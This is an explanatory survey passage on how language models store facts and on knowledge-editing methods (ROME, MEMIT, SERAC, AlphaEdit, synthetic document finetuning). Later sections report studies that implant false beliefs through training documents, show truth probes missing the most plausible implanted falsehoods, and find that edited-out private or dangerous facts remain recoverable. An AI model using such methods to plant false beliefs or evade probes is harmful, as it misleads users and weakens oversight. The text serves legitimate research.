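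Garcia and colleagues used swapping to change 10 per cent of the facts. They scored the result on whether the changed facts gave the new answers, the other facts stayed the same and the changes carried over to rephrased prompts. Swapping scored 0.999 out of 1, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. However, swapping had an advantage because the researchers had put all the facts in one replaceable part of the model. Pretrained models spread facts over many layers that also do other work.

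### Whether this is explicit storage

A fact stored in the weights stays there whatever the model is processing. Beckmann compares such facts to dispositional beliefs, which a person holds even when not thinking about them, as opposed to beliefs that are active at a given moment. By Kirsh's process criterion, a fact counts as explicit if the model can recall it in one forward pass, because recall takes the same number of layers no matter how many other facts the weights contain.

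Stricter views require an identifiable part of the weights that carries the fact. In a memory matrix built by summing vkᵀ terms, each fact has its own term, and someone who knows the key and value can subtract it. But many different sets of terms add up to the same matrix, so we can't tell from the matrix alone which facts went in.

Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP can be rewritten exactly as a memory of this kind after a suitable rescaling. This doesn't settle whether MLPs store facts this way, because the result holds for almost any large enough set of inputs and outputs, whether or not they are facts. Beckmann raises the similar problem that we can read any matrix multiplication either as recalling stored information or as combining inputs into a pattern.

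Beckmann suggests measuring how far each output property depends on a single input property by dividing the largest of the relevant weights by the sum of their sizes. If "plays basketball" gets 90 per cent of its total weight from "Michael Jordan", the ratio is 0.9, which looks like recall, whereas equal weights from ten properties give a ratio of 0.1, which looks like combination. The test first needs a reliable way to separate the overlapping properties, and he has not yet applied it to a trained model.

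The constructed MLPs meet the location criterion because researchers know exactly where the facts are and can replace them. Pretrained models meet it only roughly, because researchers can find layers and positions that matter for recalling a fact but can't isolate an entry that belongs to that fact alone. A key-value memory responds only to inputs that resemble its keys, so storing the key France with the value Paris doesn't allow it to retrieve France from Paris. Trained models often show the same limitation, recalling a fact in only one direction.

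## Whether a stored fact is held consistently

A database stores a fact once, and every query about it reads the same record. If one row pairs France with Paris, a program can use either one to look up the other, and correcting the row corrects both answers. A language model may instead store several separate associations, each of which works for only some questions about the fact. Researchers test for this by asking about the same fact in different ways.

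### Five ways to ask about one fact

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented some facts so that no model could already know them. In one pair, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. A system that holds these facts consistently should pass five kinds of test:

| Kind of consistency | Test | Consistent answer |
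|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Andoria's capital is called", or any other wording | Copperton |
| Translation | The same question in French | Copperton |
| Reversal | Copperton is the capital of which country? | Andoria |
| Negation | "The capital city of Andoria is not" | Anything except Copperton |
| Entailment | Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | The lion |

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence does not always give a valid inverse. For example, "Copperton is a city in Andoria" doesn't imply that Andoria is a city in Copperton.

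Zhang, Li and Wu further trained three pretrained models on 20 such pairs of facts, each stated plainly in ten different wordings. Llama 3 8B then answered every simple question correctly, but it gave the capital's name almost exactly the same probability after "is not" as after "is". It had learned that the words Andoria, capital and Copperton go together, which is enough to answer simple questions but not to handle negation.

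They trained a second copy on text that conveyed the facts only indirectly. A passage might say that Copperton is green, that two other cities are red and blue, and that the capital of Andoria is green. Knowing which city is the capital helps to predict the last word, but merely associating the names doesn't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two copies of Llama 3 8B.

| Training text | Simple questions | Reversed questions | Two facts combined |
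|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 100 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| Indirect references | 100 | 97.5 | 92.5 |

A model can store the same fact in a more or less usable form, depending on the text it learned the fact from. With only 20 pairs of facts, we can't tell how well this would work at the scale of an encyclopedia.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a much more complete failure. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the largest model, which has 175 billion weights.

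| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

A model trained on sentences that put the name before the description gave the right name no more probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Berglund and colleagues tried smaller and larger models, more data, and extra celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, but none of this helped. GPT-4 could reverse a statement given in the prompt, so it could identify the two orders as equivalent.

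"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time. When given the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33 per cent of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence because it includes only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction. We also don't know how often its training text put the parent first.

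The training process explains much of this. Training on a sentence that names Daphne Barrington and then describes her adjusts the weights so that the description becomes more probable after her name. The model predicts her name before it has read the description, so this adjustment does not directly make the name more probable after the description.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved that a one-layer transformer trained only on facts stated in one direction gives every candidate name the same score when asked the reverse question. They found that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data can fix the problem, although these sentences contain no information about who is married to whom.

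A simplified case with one couple shows why. Suppose the model learns that Alice's husband is Bob, and that Alice is Alice and Bob is Bob. We can write the strength of each association in a small matrix:

| | Given Alice | Given Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer Alice | 1 | x |
| Answer Bob | 1 | 1 |

The training data doesn't determine x, the reverse association. But training of this kind favours matrices with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be lower when the columns are multiples of each other. With x = 0 the norm is √5 (about 2.24). With x = 1 the columns are identical and the norm falls to 2, so training moves towards storing the reverse fact as well. Without the two identity entries, the smallest matrix has a 1 for the forward fact and zeros everywhere else, including at x.

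The proof assumes fixed attention and a vector for "wife" that is exactly the opposite of the vector for "husband". A pretrained model with a billion weights reached at most 50 per cent on real-world reversals with this method, up from almost zero.

Most other remedies train the model to predict facts in the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but names left intact. They argue that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare in a collection of any size and may never appear in the other order.

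Another method hides words in a passage and trains the model to fill them in from the text on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used it on Gemma 3 4B in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, and the model correctly answered 45 per cent of reversed questions about invented celebrities. Accuracy fell to zero when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

They then looked for a single record of the fact inside the repaired models. In the MLP layers, the vectors for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart. In the Gemma model, a linear probe could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. The simplest reading is that the model had stored two entries, although the probe might have missed a more complicated link. Correct answers in both directions are therefore poor evidence that a model stores the fact once,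 as a database does.

### Memorising a fact and extracting it

A model can also memorise a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. Allen-Zhu and Li studied this with biographies of invented people, each giving details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They found that a model could reproduce the biographies and still fail questions about them. If every biography appears only once and lists the details in the same order, the model can learn to produce the employer after a particular stretch of text without linking it to the person's name. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, report that reliable extraction required five paraphrases of each biography, with the details in different orders.

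A model that can recall a fact may not be able to use it in other ways. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models which could recall a birthday had trouble with simple operations on it, such as classifying the month as even or odd, unless they wrote out the birthday first.

How consistently a language model answers differently worded versions of the same question depends heavily on its training after pretraining. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, asked models with 7 to 13 billion weights for the dates of events, wording each question in several ways. Models that had only been pretrained gave stable, correct answers less than 15 per cent of the time, compared with 79 to 90 per cent for models trained further as assistants. Part of this gap may come from the format, since a model that has only learned to continue text hasn't been trained to answer questions.

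### Combining two facts

Someone who knows that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the town of Showing can work out where Russ's spouse was born. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of cases in which a model gets both facts right but gets the question that combines them wrong.

Measuring this gap is hard because a model may answer the combined question correctly without combining the separate facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model is likely to guess "United States" if her name often appears near those words in its training data.

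Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts to avoid shortcuts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on the spouses and birthplaces of fictional characters, and kept the two facts about each couple in separate documents. For 450 couples, the training data also included a question that required both facts, along with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine them. For the other 243, all four models recalled the single facts but did no better than chance on the combined question when they had to answer immediately. They did well when they could write out the steps.

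Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem lies with Hay, the link between the facts. Training on the first fact teaches the model to output "Hay", while training on the second teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Within one forward pass, the output of the first lookup may not be in a form that the second can use. A chain of thought solves this because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back as an ordinary token.

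Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine two facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also correctly answered about 20 per cent of questions that required combining an invented first fact with a real second one, such as who created a fictional person's favourite programming language. It could recall only about 65 per cent of the real facts, so it combined roughly a third of the pairs it could have. No shortcut explains this result, and it agrees with the Dallas example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step.

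Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a mechanism for the failure in small transformers trained from scratch. The lower layers looked up the linking entity correctly. But when a fact had appeared in training only on its own, the lower layers had always found the answer, so the upper layers had learned only to pass it to the output and had not learned to look up the fact themselves. When the researchers made the network run through the same layers twice, the second lookup could use whatever the first one used, and the network succeeded on every kind of combination they tested.

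Training a language model on combined facts, such as when a person's friend was born, seems to help only with the people that training covers. Karmim and colleagues trained small models on 100,000 artificial biographies and gave each person a closest friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97 per cent of questions that needed one fact but almost none that needed two. The researchers then added text that stated combined facts about some of the people. Accuracy on two-fact questions rose to as much as 76 per cent for these people but stayed at 1 or 2 per cent for everyone else. The models had apparently learned more associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

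Current large models do much better than this, though still poorly by the standard of a database. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with reasoning switched off, on questions such as what year the director of *Jaws* was born. They counted only questions for which the model knew every fact involved. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

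| Facts to combine | From memory | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64 | 100 |
| 4 or more | at most 12 | 81 or less |

In the prompt condition, the facts used invented names and were mixed with 16 similar chains, so the models could not answer from memory. Their score of 100 per cent therefore shows that they can follow a link between two facts without writing anything down. They have difficulty doing so when the facts are stored in their weights. The scores from memory may be too high because the researchers could not check which names had appeared together in the training text, although they did remove questions whose first and last items were directly linked in the Wikidata database.

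Models also need a lot of training to learn to combine facts in the prompt. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* tested transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, on prompts with three birth years and three statements that each gave two people the same birth year. The transformers answered about half of the questions correctly, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

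Having a model write out its reasoning removes much of the problem but not all of it. Yu and colleagues looked only at questions where the model reliably knew each date and had answered each part correctly on its own. Allowing a chain of thought cut failures on these questions to between a third and a fifth. How a model was trained also mattered. Three models knew the dates about equally well, but when comparing two dates, one never failed, another failed 12 per cent of the time and the third failed 47 per cent of the time. Each figure comes from 25 questions or fewer.

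### The same fact in another language

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested whether language models can state in Persian a fact they learned in English. The researchers removed every Persian mention of certain entities from the training data, so that the model could have learned about them only in English. The transfer score was 39.9 per cent, so some of the facts were available in Persian but most were not.

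In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) found that models' consistency across languages varied with language family and script. Training on sentences that switch between languages was among the most promising remedies for inconsistency.

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared several remedies on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on familiar kinds of question but not the highest consistency. A method that rewarded agreement between languages directly gave the most consistent answers, but the gain disappeared when models had to answer in their own words. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers that it has produced itself, carried over best to free answers and to new languages. None of the methods was best at everything,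 so raising accuracy and making a model hold one fact for all languages appear to be partly separate tasks.

### Facts that the training text mentions once

Adam Kalai and colleagues explained in 2025 why language models also give confident wrong answers about facts they don't know. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no rule, so a model that hasn't learned a person's birthday can only guess.

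The argument uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how often the model will be asked about a fact it has never seen. If many of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, the sample must have missed many others, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably overlooked some. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It will state the wrong dates confidently because the text it imitates gives dates and rarely contains "I don't know".

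Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model gets for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 75 per cent.

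Measured error rates vary with the kind of question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that, on average, chatbots correctly answered 88.1 per cent of questions about emerging news. Gemini 3 Flash made a mistake about once in 22 questions and GPT-5 about once in seven. News this recent is unlikely to be in the models' weights, so these figures mostly measure how well the chatbots find and read current reports. Balesni and colleagues' experiment, in which Llama 3 8B scored 65 per cent on real facts, is closer to a test of memory, but that model is small and dates from 2024.

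### Whether a model believes what it has stored

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model counts as a belief:

- Accuracy: the representation is right about the world reasonably often.
- Coherence: it respects logic, so that a statement and its negation do not both count as true.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, from capitals to chemistry.
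- Use: the model relies on it in producing its answers.

Most attempts to find such a representation train a probe to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal vectors. These truth probes can score well on statements like those they were trained on, but some early ones did badly when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated statements in 2023. A probe that responds to familiar combinations of words would fail in this way, since "Paris is not the capital of France" contains the same combination as the true sentence.

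Later probes handled negation better when their training data included negated statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also changed models' internal vectors along the direction that such a probe had found, and the models then tended to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that the models use that direction, which a probe alone can't provide. It is still difficult to tell whether a probe detects truth or something closely correlated with it. If most people accept nearly all the true statements in the training data, the probe may be detecting what people would say is true.

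Failing one test of consistency doesn't rule out belief, because people are inconsistent too. Many can name the line that follows another in a song but not the one before it. Failing to distinguish a fact from its negation is more serious. We would not say that someone believed Copperton was the capital of Andoria if they were equally ready to say that it wasn't. The Llama model trained on plain statements was equally likely to produce either claim, although it was predicting text, and a prediction need not be an assertion. The copy trained on indirect references distinguished "is" from "is not", and it could reverse the facts and combine them. It comes closer to believing what it has stored, so whether a model believes a fact can depend on the text it learned the fact from.

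## Why overrides and patches can leave the model unfixed

When a model gives a wrong answer, the quickest remedy is to force the right answer to that one question. A change of this kind is an override. It returns a chosen answer on certain inputs, whatever the model would otherwise compute, and leaves every other answer as it was. If f is the original model, T is the set of inputs that trigger the override and c(x) is the answer chosen for input x, the patched model f′ is

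f′(x) = c(x), if x is in T

f′(x) = f(x), otherwise

A model with an override has the same form as Kripke's quus, which follows addition except where a condition applies. The override gives the answers we want in the exceptional cases, but the model's other answers may be wrong.

### A patch for 68 + 57

Suppose a model adds and subtracts column by column but never carries or borrows. It outputs 115 for the prompt "68+57=". An engineer adds an override that returns 125 for exactly this prompt, then tries three related questions.

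| Question | Right answer | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68+57= | 125 | 115 | 125 |
| 57+68= | 125 | 115 | 115 |
| 125−57= | 68 | 78 | 78 |
| A theatre sells 68 tickets on Saturday and 57 on Sunday. How many is that? | 125 | 115 | 115 |

The patch does nothing for 57 + 68 because that prompt is a different string. It also leaves the model inconsistent, since adding 57 to 68 now gives 125 but subtracting 57 from 125 gives 78. It would help with the theatre problem only if the model wrote "68+57=" in its reasoning, because that text would trigger the patch.

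A looser trigger can create new errors. If the override applies whenever a prompt contains "68+57=", it also applies to "368+57=", and the model answers 125 instead of 425.

### The argument against overrides

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An override changes the answers to a finite list of inputs.
2. The error it corrects also affects an unlimited number of other inputs.
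3. The override does not touch the mechanism that answers those other inputs.
4. So the model will keep making the same error on them.

Premise 1 is true when the trigger is a list of strings, but a trigger can also be a pattern that covers unlimited inputs, such as every prompt that asks for the sum of two numbers. The patch must then produce unlimited answers, so it has to contain a procedure for adding, such as a calculator. The argument doesn't apply to a patch like this, because the patch replaces the faulty mechanism for every input it recognises.

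Premise 2 is true of addition, where one faulty step spoils every sum that uses it. An error about a fact need not spread this way, so whether an override is enough depends on how isolated the fact is. Very little follows from an office's telephone number, so an override that recognised every way of asking for it would be a complete repair. But a person's date of birth determines their age, their star sign and whether they are older than their sister, and far more facts depend on which city is a country's capital.

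Premise 3 is true by definition if software outside the network intercepts the prompt. If engineers change the weights, they may have changed the mechanism itself, and the only way to find out is by experiment. The usual definition of a successful edit doesn't separate the two cases. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) defines an edit as a query paired with a desired answer, and the edited model should return that answer when given the query. An override with a single trigger meets this definition. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers have traditionally also checked that the new answer carries over to paraphrases and that unrelated answers stay the same. An override with a longer list of triggers could also pass those tests.

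One way to test premise 3 for arithmetic is to correct some sums and see whether the others recover. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this with the 81 sums of two numbers from 1 to 9. It trains a small model to give a fixed wrong answer to every sum, then trains it on the right answers to 57 of them. If the other 24 also recover, the training has restored something that the sums share; if they don't, it has worked like 57 separate overrides. The manual gives no results.

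### ROME, MEMIT and SERAC

Most of the evidence about premise 3 comes from knowledge editing, which alters a trained model so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced along with causal tracing. It relies on their reading of an MLP layer's second matrix, W, as a key-value memory. To make the key k return a new value v, it replaces W with

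Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The factor v − Wk is the difference between the output we want for k and the current one. The matrix C, calculated from a sample of Wikipedia, summarises which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying k by C⁻¹ turns the change away from directions that other keys use. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v.

Suppose a layer stores the facts that the Space Needle and Pike Place Market are both in Seattle. Their keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the two entries of the output measure support for Seattle and for Paris. A matrix W with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0) gives (1, 0), or Seattle, for both keys. We want the Space Needle to give (0, 1), or Paris, so v − Wk is (−1, 1). The table shows the results of the edit with and without C, which we calculate from just these two keys.

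| Weights | Output for the Space Needle | Output for the market |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Edited without C | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Edited with C | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Without C, the edit also changes the market's stored location to Paris, because the two keys overlap. C makes the change follow the direction (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to the market's key, so the market's location stays Seattle. A real layer stores too many facts for C to remove all such interference.

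Meng and colleagues obtain k by putting random prefixes before the subject's name and averaging the layer's activity at the last token of the name. They find v by searching for an output vector that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris". A second term in the search penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower.

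The vector that the subject's name produces therefore triggers a ROME edit, so the edit applies much more broadly than one triggered by an exact string. In a test of 10,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer to 99.8 per cent of the edited statements and 88.1 per cent of their paraphrases, compared with about 22 per cent before editing. But a question about which landmarks are in Paris doesn't contain the Space Needle's name, so the edit can't directly affect the answer.

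MEMIT extends ROME by spreading the changes over several layers, so it can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit, a later method, confines the changes to directions that have almost no effect on the facts the model already stores.

SERAC, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, leaves the original model's weights unchanged and stores corrections in a separate memory. A classifier predicts whether a prompt falls within the scope of a stored correction. If it does, a second, smaller model answers using that correction; otherwise the original model answers as before. This is an override in the sense defined above, with T as the set of prompts that the classifier accepts. Premise 3 is true of SERAC, so its success depends on how well the classifier identifies everything that a correction affects.

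### Implied facts and negations

Changing one fact in a model can require changing others. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that changes Beyoncé's latest album from *Renaissance* to *Cowboy Carter*. The model's count of her studio albums must then rise to eight, while her birthplace must stay the same. If the model names the new album but still counts seven, the edit has changed its reply without updating a fact that depends on it.

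In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues built a set of such tests, called RippleEdits, and found that the main editing methods often failed to make the further changes that an edit implied. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The edits' effective trigger set covered the edited question and close variants of it but missed many of the new fact's consequences.

Negation is an even simpler test. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied nine weight-editing methods to two models, making 2,000 edits from each of four collections of facts. One edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They then gave the models both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and the same words followed by "not". The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, edited with MEMIT, produced the new answer.

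| Collection | After "is" | After "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 |

Liu and colleagues also made the edits with negated sentences, so that the model learned to complete "is not" with "English". On Multi-CounterFact, the edited model then gave the new answer 81.5 per cent of the time when the question had no "not" in it. They conclude that editing mostly links the name to the new answer, and that the words in between matter little.

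They describe the failure as total on all four collections, but the last row of the table contradicts this. It is also unclear how much of the failure the edits caused. The main results do not show how often an unedited model says "French" after "is not", and as we saw earlier, Llama 3 8B can learn a fact from plain statements without distinguishing it from its negation.

A second test avoids this problem by asking the model to judge whether edited claims, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", are true or false. After MEMIT edits from Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer 93.4 per cent of the time when completing the sentences but judged them true only 37.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50 per cent. This is what we would expect if the old facts were still in the model.

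### What happens to the old fact

Meng and colleagues edited the middle MLP layers because causal tracing had located facts there, and the success of the edits seemed to confirm this. In 2023, Peter Hase and three co-authors tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by editing facts at different layers and comparing the success of each edit with the tracing results. They found that the tracing results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

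A successful edit is weak evidence that anyone has found and changed the stored fact. If several layers contribute to recalling it, a strong enough signal from any suitable layer could outweigh the others. ROME's formula allows for this because it cancels one layer's old output for one key and leaves the other layers unchanged.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether the old fact survives an edit. They looked for a single set of weights in the edited layer, called the mask, that would undo edits of many different facts when set to zero. They trained the mask on 3,000 edits to make the model prefer its old answers, while removing few weights and otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. They then applied it to edits of other facts involving the same ten relations. The figures in the table are percentages.

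| Method | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer more probable than new | Original top answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Before the mask was applied, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2 per cent of cases. The mask was built without the facts in this test, so it could not have supplied the answers. The old answers must still have been stored in the model, which means most of these edits had suppressed the old fact without erasing it.

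Holmov and colleagues also looked at how the suppression works. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the answer as it normally does. Attention in later layers then picked up this signal much more strongly than usual, while the later MLP layers contributed roughly as before. The average probability of the answer was 0.045 for the original facts and 0.87 for those ROME inserted. The mask removed both the oversized signal and the extra attention.

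When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that edits need this mechanism, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without those weights, so other mechanisms must exist. The mask also failed to reverse between 18 and 32 per cent of the unseen edits. Some of those edits may have done more lasting damage to the old fact.

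Premise 3 therefore seems largely true of ROME and MEMIT, even though both change the weights. This matters most when an edit is meant to remove private or dangerous information. Such an edit might stop the model from revealing the information in response to ordinary questions but leave it available to anyone who can alter the weights.

### Edits after further training

Companies often adapt a model to a new task by training it further, or fine-tuning it, so a useful correction has to survive this training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning, using training data unrelated to the edited facts. It found that edits are often fragile, but not in every model. In one of the worst cases, Llama 2 gave the new answer for 93 per cent of 1,000 facts after editing with AlphaEdit,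 but for only 24 per cent after all its weights were trained on questions about everyday reasoning. Under the same conditions, GPT-J's success rate hardly changed, falling from 99.3 to 99.0 per cent.

A model that loses an edit does not always return to its old answer. One model originally gave Paris as the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked. Editing changed this to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London.

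Cheng and colleagues found that training only the layers they had not edited can damage edits more than training all the layers. In Llama 2, it reduced the success of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from 100 to 60 per cent, while training all the layers reduced it to 91 per cent. They had expected the edits to survive, and suggest that each layer changes more when training is confined to fewer layers. Holmov and colleagues' results offer another possible reason, at least for methods like ROME. If an edit works by sending an unusually strong signal to later layers, changing how those layers respond could disable it.

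Unedited facts fared better than edited ones. The share of correct answers about related subjects rose from 72 per cent after editing to 80 per cent after the training that did not change the edited layers. Part of this rise may have come from removing the edits' side effects, but the contrast still suggests that the model stored the edited facts less securely than those it learned in pretraining.

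### Training on documents

An alternative is to teach a fact the way pretraining does, through many different texts. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a chosen claim for granted, and researchers train the target model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with the most effective of 20 prompts asserting the claim in *Believe It or Not*. They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The training set for each claim contained 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

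Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply the model believed each claim by testing generality, robustness and internal representation. The generality tests asked about the claim only indirectly. If the claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the researchers might ask the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They explain that the budget depends on the claim because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Prompting and document training both affected such answers, but AlphaEdit mostly did not.

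To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to rely on common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models given the claim in a prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents usually maintained it and sometimes tried to convince the opposing model. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

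Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the exception. A model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The training documents had changed how the model calculated without removing its knowledge that the law was false. So even this method can behave like an override with a very large set of triggers.

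The internal evidence was less clear. After both prompting and document training, ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the real facts they replaced as false. This happened even in the prompted models, which gave up the claims under pressure, so passing such a probe is poor evidence of a lasting change. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a mixture of true and false claims, many of them implanted. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. The model may still have believed the falsehoods they detected, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise and the probes may have picked up traces of those words.

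The comparison favours document training in one respect. AlphaEdit changes one short association at a time, but each claim came with a detailed background story. The researchers had to split these stories into single sentences for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's poor results therefore don't show that it would do as badly with a fact that fits in one sentence.

How well these results apply to repairs is also uncertain, because Slocum and colleagues replaced true beliefs with false ones. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues point out that almost all tests of editing do this, and cite earlier evidence that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake. However, a true correction should fit better with the rest of what a model knows, and the claim about gravity seems to have failed because it fit poorly.

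Document training also requires a separate training run for each new set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training a single model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document was preceded by its fact in a special tag, and they then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9 per cent in the original Qwen3-8B to 86 per cent with 10,000 training facts. When users challenged the answers, the model stuck to the fact less well than models trained on that specific fact.

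Sutradhar and Roger also found that training on documents about a single fact made models worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, while their shared model kept most of this ability. Document training can therefore change more in a model than the fact it is meant to teach.

### What a correct edit would be

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue that often nobody knows how a correctly edited model would answer, though we have assumed so far that someone does. Philosophers have long studied how a rational person should revise their beliefs when they learn something new, but they have no accepted general theory.

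A new fact may leave several possibilities open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian or both something else, and it isn't clear which nationality the model should now give for Obama. Stranger claims are even harder to work through. If the moon were made of cheese, we would have to decide whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and lied about it. Nobody can write an answer key for edits like these, so we can't test whether they have spread to all their consequences.

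Arithmetic doesn't have this problem as long as the correction is true. If a model gets 68 + 57 wrong, addition already determines the right answers to 57 + 68, 125 − 57 and the question about the theatre. But if the model accepts a false correction, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and keeps the rest of arithmetic, it follows that 4 equals 5, that 0 equals 1, and that any sum can have any answer. Hase and colleagues mention this example and suggest that it may be reasonable not to require any method of revising beliefs to handle it.

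Edits also lack the context that people use to interpret a claim. Someone who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so, whether the tower has moved, or whether the speaker means another building. An editing method typically receives only the prompt and the new answer.

A language model also may not have a single set of beliefs to revise. Its training text comes from many writers who disagree, so the model may represent what different kinds of writers would say instead of holding a view of its own. If so, it is unclear whose belief an edit changes, which could explain why an edit affects the model's answers in some contexts but not in others. Training models to be truthful assistants may give them something closer to their own beliefs, but Hase and colleagues think nobody knows how much it does so.

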